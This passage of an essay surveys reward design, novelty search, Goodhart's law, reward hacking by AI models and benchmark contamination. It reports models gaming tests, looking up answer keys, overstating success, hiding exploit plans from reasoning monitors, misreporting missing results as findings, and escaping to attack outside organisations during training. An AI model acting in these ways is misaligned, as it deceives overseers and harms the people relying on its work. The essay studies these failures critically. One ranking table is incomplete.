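All these methods still use human judgement as the measure. A preference model learns it from raters' choices, and a rubric records what experts consider important, either as they state it or as inferred from their answers. A model judge learns it indirectly, from human text and usually from human ratings too. The system being trained can still reach a high score in its own way, but an overly detailed rubric can reduce this freedom. For example, a rubric item that requires an answer to follow the expert's order of reasoning prescribes a method, much as the planned flight line did for racing drones.

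Silver and Sutton would say that most of these judges score an answer before its effects are known. A doctor who marks advice against a rubric is judging whether it sounds right, like an expert who scores a cake by reading the recipe. A grounded reward would depend on whether the patient got better. Such rewards are slow and expensive to collect, and no model should learn by trying out bad medical advice on patients. For a story, though, much of the writer's goal is the reader's reaction, so asking readers comes close to measuring the goal itself.

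Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, avoid judges altogether by rewarding the shape of a model's reasoning. Their program groups similar steps, such as planning, calculating and checking, and draws a link between two groups whenever one follows the other. The reward is

C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

where C measures how often a group's neighbours are also linked to each other, and L is the average number of links between two groups. Reasoning that moves in a loop between planning, calculating and checking has C = 1 and L = 1, so it gets the maximum reward of 1. Reasoning that passes through four groups in a row and never returns has C = 0 and L = 1.67, and gets 0.375.

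This reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound. Yet it improved a small model's scores on open-ended tasks by 30 to 35 per cent, depending on the learning algorithm, and did better than training on pairs of answers with the preferred one labelled. The reward may have brought out habits the model already had, since the model belongs to the Qwen family and an earlier Qwen model improved at mathematics even with random rewards. It is therefore too early to conclude that good advice has a particular form.

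### When the objective blocks the way

Even an exact measure of success can be a poor guide to achieving it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which seems to trap them further, so a search that rewards only visible progress would never make that first move.

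Lehman and Stanley tested this with simulated robots in mazes. Each robot had sensors for the distance to nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and a small neural network steered it. An evolutionary algorithm kept a population of 250 networks and made altered copies of the highest-scoring ones. In the ordinary version, a robot scored higher the shorter its final straight-line distance to the goal. The harder maze had dead ends that came close to the goal, while the real route first led away from it, so robots on that route scored worse than robots stuck in a dead end.

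The alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the goal. It scores a robot by how far its finishing point is from those of other robots, past and present:

novelty = average distance to the k nearest finishing points

A robot scores highly if it ends up in an empty part of the maze, even one further from the goal, and scores almost nothing if it ends up in the same dead end as many others. Once robots have filled the easy places, they can score well only by learning to steer through harder ones, and eventually one of them reaches the goal.

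| | Novelty search | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Harder maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Novelty search took about 18,000 trials on average to solve the easier maze, compared with about 56,000 when robots were rewarded for closeness to the goal. On the harder maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing robots at random. In a test with simulated two-legged robots, those evolved by novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance.

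In the maze experiment, distance along the corridors would have been a better objective than straight-line distance, because it would have led the robots directly to the goal. A sceptic can therefore say that the experiment shows only that the objective was badly chosen. But someone would have had to know the route to compute the better one, and on a hard problem nobody does. Stanley makes a similar point in workshop slides about Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Visitors eventually bred a convincing skull, but a program that rewarded resemblance to that skull still produced terrible results after 30,000 generations. The pictures that led to the skull had not looked like skulls, and visitors had kept them because they were interesting in other ways.

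A more serious objection is that novelty must itself be defined. Lehman and Stanley chose to compare finishing points because they knew that location matters in a maze, and they say the measure must suit the problem. When they counted robots as alike if they finished equally far from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. When they opened the maze's outer wall, robots could keep finding new places to stop outside it, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. The ordinary objective did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100.

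Novelty search still needs a precise test of success. A program checked whether each robot had come within five units of the goal and stopped the search when one had. An evaluator can therefore judge success exactly even when its score, or something close to it, is a bad objective for the search.

Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find rough solutions and an ordinary objective to refine them, because novelty search doesn't reward improving a solution it has already found. They don't claim that novelty search is better in general. They cite a 2009 study by Jean-Baptiste Mouret, in which novelty alone solved the maze fastest, but rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal gave more exact solutions. Later systems, such as Go-Explore and AlphaEvolve, also combine a search for variety with a score.

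## What happens when the measure and the goal come apart?

In Lehman and Stanley's harder maze, selecting robots by their straight-line distance to the goal mostly produced robots stuck in dead ends. That distance was a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of what they actually want. A chess program needs no proxy for success, because winning is the goal. But a programmer who wants working code has to use a set of tests as a proxy, and a company that wants helpful answers has to use raters' approval.

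Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Goodhart's law*, as people now usually state it, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law applies to AI systems in training and to researchers competing on a benchmark.

### Why choosing the highest score disappoints

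Suppose a language model writes many answers to a question. Their true quality, V, averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A judge gives each answer the score V + X, where X is an error that averages zero, has the same standard deviation and is unrelated to quality. If both follow a bell curve, quality and luck contribute equally to a high score, so on average

true quality = 50 + (score − 50)/2

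The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers will score about 96, which is 46 points above average, but its true quality will be only about 73. Half of the apparent gain is luck. Choosing by score still yields an answer about 23 points better than average, while a judge who made no errors would have found one about 32 points better.

The outcome can be worse if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. Suppose the scoring program also has a bug that adds 100 points to one answer in 10,000, regardless of quality. The best-scoring of 100 answers probably won't have triggered the bug, and will be about 18 points better than average. Among 100,000 answers, about ten will have triggered it, and one of those will score highest. Its true quality will be only about 11 points above average, so searching a thousand times as many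 answers has made the result worse. If the errors have no upper limit and true quality is not heavy-tailed, the gain in true quality eventually shrinks to zero as the search grows.

Developers often penalise a model for drifting from a reference policy, as the designers of AlphaStar and R1-Zero did. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that the penalty doesn't always help. If errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an extremely high proxy reward despite the penalty and be no more useful than the reference policy. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the best policy under the penalty is more useful than the reference policy. But real errors are seldom independent of what the system does, since a system that finds a bug can trigger it every time.

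Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect in 2022. They needed a "true" reward that they could compute, so they used a large preference model in place of human raters and trained smaller preference models on its judgements to serve as proxies. As they selected harder for a proxy's score, that score kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell. When they picked the best of many answers, the true reward followed the curve

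R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true reward peaks at 1 when d is 2 and is back to zero when d is 4. Bigger proxy models and more training data delayed the fall. The experiments compared one model with another, so they don't tell us how soon real people would notice the answers getting worse.

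### The boat that kept circling

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, repeatedly crashing and catching fire. On average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players, without finishing the race. The drone racers' reward prevented such circling by penalising any movement away from the next gate. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also describes a simulated claw that learned to hover in front of a ball, which made the person judging it think it had grasped the ball.

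The usual name for such behaviour is *reward hacking*, and Joar Skalse and colleagues gave it a formal definition in 2022. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

proxy(A) < proxy(B) but true(A) > true(B)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one behavior to another can raise it while lowering the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean three rooms and its owner values each equally, but the proxy counts only the kitchen. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, even though the owner would prefer it. This proxy is hackable because it leaves out two rooms, even though it values the kitchen correctly.

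Skalse and colleagues also proved that if a policy may mix its actions at random in any proportion, only two kinds of proxy for a standard reward cannot be hacked: those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, and those that give every policy the same score. Nearly every proxy is therefore hackable in principle, but in practice the outcome depends on whether training finds a policy that exploits it. A proxy that works well for a weak system may therefore fail for a stronger one.

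### Passing the tests without doing the task

Language models that write code have many opportunities to exploit a proxy, because a program scores their work and they can often run commands on the same computer. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that the newest models were trying to raise their scores by altering the tests or finding the answers the scoring program used. They often succeeded, even though METR had designed the tasks to resist this and had tested them on people and AI agents.

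Telling the models not to exploit a task made little difference. In METR's figures, which Rogero reproduces, models exploited it in 80 per cent of runs both with the original instructions and when told not to cheat. The rate was 70 per cent when they were told not to reward hack, and 95 per cent when they were asked to use methods the task's designer had probably intended.

The rate of reward hacking varies widely between tests. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), it ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, the model that DeepSeek trained without worked solutions. But the later Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the test in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had a model review 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's runs on a benchmark of real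 programming problems. The reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the successful runs as cases where Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

*EvilGenie* (2025) finds some reward hacking on clear problems and much more on ambiguous ones, where a model can't tell exactly what the user wants. Newer Anthropic models exploited this benchmark less often, but the study warns that this may only be because they could solve its problems properly, and that they might still exploit harder ones. The high rate for Opus 4.6 on MirrorCode fits that explanation.

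The rate of exploits is also tricky to measure. Dividing exploits by all attempts would give a model that fails every test a rate of zero, so *Countdown-Code* (2026) divides by the attempts that pass the visible tests. It also doesn't treat failing further, hidden tests as proof of an exploit, because an ordinary mistake can cause the same failure.

It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies in which the rate generally rose with capability, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third in which it fell. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skills, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by permitted means. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried prohibited means at least some of the time, with no clear trend as capability grew.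 AISI concludes that how often a model cheats depends substantially on how developers train it, not just on its ability. When a setup error by AISI made one task impossible, the model persisted to the point of running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

Exploits can make a test almost useless. METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way, and the estimate depended mostly on how it scored those runs:

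| Runs in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measure of what the model can do. Leaving the runs out seems the fairest choice, but it removed all the data on several of the longest tasks.

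### Does the habit spread, and what reduces it?

If a model earns reward by exploiting its tests, reinforcement learning makes the exploit more likely, just as it would a good solution. The model may also learn something more general, such as to look for whatever the grading program will accept. Axel Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested this by training OpenAI's o3 on conflicting information about what users wanted and what the grader would reward. According to Rogero's summary, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and this tendency grew as its original training progressed.

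Mia Taylor and colleagues reported in 2025 that several models trained to imitate about a thousand harmless examples of gaming a grader went on to game graders on new tasks. One of the models, GPT-4.1, also gave some dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down. The researchers constructed the examples for the experiment, so the result doesn't show that exploits a model finds during ordinary training have the same effect.

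Some evidence comes from real use. The research group Transluce examined transcripts of programmers working with AI agents and often found agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts contained a severe case. But models that have learned to please raters are also known to overstate their success, so the overstatement may not have come from exploiting tests.

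Making tests harder to exploit generally helps, but a model that can't use one shortcut may try another. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked commands that its agents had used to fetch solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried other commands. Training a model to have good values doesn't reliably prevent this kind of behaviour. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a small OpenAI model that received such training and then practised on programming tasks it could exploit. The researchers then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so no proper solution could pass. The model exploited these tests despite its earlier values training.

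Developers can also monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which sometimes describes the exploit. But Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for such reasoning can teach it to keep exploiting the task without writing down its plan. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's policy of not training against this reasoning. Even without such penalties, AISI found that models often wrote nothing about a prohibited action before taking it. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described the action as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, which is one reason AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive.

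### Right answers with empty reasoning

A model can also earn its reward for a correct answer while writing reasoning that contributes nothing to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with two measures. First, they cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and made it answer immediately. If the final answer is as likely after the opening words as at the end, the reasoning hasn't affected it. Second, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to work it out, with and without seeing the question. If that model gives the same answer both times, the reasoning contains enough to reach an answer on its own.

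Training a model with 3 billion weights on 40 kinds of puzzle, with rewards only for correct answers, improved its accuracy. But its written reasoning came to matter less to the answer on 19 of the 40, and became less sufficient for reaching the answer on 17. On puzzles that involved transforming a grid of numbers, for example, the reasoning often shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. The reasoning's importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

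Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning. Where both measures had ended up low, it did about as well as before, so it had apparently never needed the reasoning. This explanation is less worrying than deliberate concealment, but it still means that checking the reasoning doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

Both of their remedies worked. On eight puzzles where the model's reasoning was nearly empty, they first trained it to imitate a stronger model's solutions. With 64 solutions, the reasoning mattered more and became clearer during later training. With enough solutions, accuracy also rose, from about 30 per cent to between 50 and 63 per cent. The second remedy, adding either measure to the reward, improved both measures without lowering accuracy. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so they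 removed such copies, and the improvement remained. The models were small and most of the puzzles were short. Larger models on harder problems probably depend more on what they write, since they can't work out the answer in one step.

### When a research field aims at its benchmarks

Benchmark scores can become misleading even when nobody intends to exploit the benchmark. ImageNet's rankings held up well under years of competition, partly because every network trained on the same pictures. Language models, however, train on much of the internet, where people post test questions and discuss the answers. The presence of this test material in training data is called *contamination*, and it can make a weaker model look better than a stronger one because it has trained on more of the test.

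In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a popular set, to check whether models had scored well on the originals because of earlier practice. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest scored only slightly lower. Moritz Hardt, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recommends giving every model the same practice material before the test, which removes the advantage of having practised earlier. But outsiders can do this only with models they can train further.

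A model with access to the web can also find the answers during the test. In Anthropic's tests on a benchmark of hard web searches, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. Rogero counts two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's testing on the 2,500-question benchmark of that name, says that Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had another Claude model review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site.

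Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a different problem. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place across three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Now add two weak models, C and D, which come below both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average place |
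|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging the scores themselves would avoid this, but tasks with widely spread scores would then count for more than tasks where all the models score alike. Hardt compares the problem to voting, where no method of combining rankings is perfect, and says that more varied sets of tasks are necessarily more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

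A model's benchmark rank can depend as much on scoring rules as on ability. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer some questions for safety reasons, and an older model answered them instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers accepted the older model's answers, but dropped significantly when they counted refusals as failures. A measure can also rely on surprisingly few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the time-horizon measure had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models improved during 2025.

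Using models as judges doesn't remove the need for people. According to Hardt, such judges favour their own output. Researchers can correct for a judge's bias by comparing some of its verdicts with human ones. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human verdicts would. For example, adding a million verdicts from the judge to 1,000 human ones can't make the result more accurate than 2,000 human verdicts would.

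### Exam scores and paid work

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. The exam consists of difficult academic questions with definite answers. The index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent.

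The two percentages aren't on the same scale, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the exam overstates ability. Whole projects are also harder to get right than single questions, because one bad part can make the whole project unacceptable. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year shows that models have become much more useful for paid work as well as better at exams.

Still, some of the gap seems to come from what exams leave out. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that employees of Epoch AI, a research organisation, do regularly. The best two met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, and the work on every task would still have needed revision or rejection. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that took judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit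 so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), reports that none of six newer and older models met the standard for employees.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) finds a similar unevenness inside the company. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. But agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. Newer benchmarks are meant to cover professional work directly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on one of these, Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*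 (2026) notes that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard left out nine that a substitute model had handled.

### Can better evaluators keep up?

Defenders of explicit measures can reply that people have fixed failures like these many times. The boat's designers could have rewarded progress along the course. Testers can write new questions, hide the tests, block websites and mark stolen answers wrong. The Remote Labor Index is one such fix, since it measures something closer to what employers want than an exam does. An explicit measure is also easier to fix than an expert's general impression, because everyone can see what it rewards.

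This reply is persuasive when someone notices the failure and can fix it before it does much harm. According to Rogero, OpenAI went over two months in 2026 without noticing that its models were exploiting an internal software system during training, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out in July, when the system crashed. It fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. They then got onto the internet and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to do better on their assigned tests.

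The measures closest to the real goal, such as careful human judgement, are too slow for training. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at its questions. If a person took ten minutes to judge each one, that would take about 440 years of full-time work. Developers therefore have to train on a faster measure, even if they use human judgement for the final test. People also can't judge everything well. AISI warns that successful cheating is especially dangerous in fields such as AI safety research, where it is hard to tell whether the work has succeeded.

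A falling rate of detected exploits would be ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less visible misbehaviour, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.
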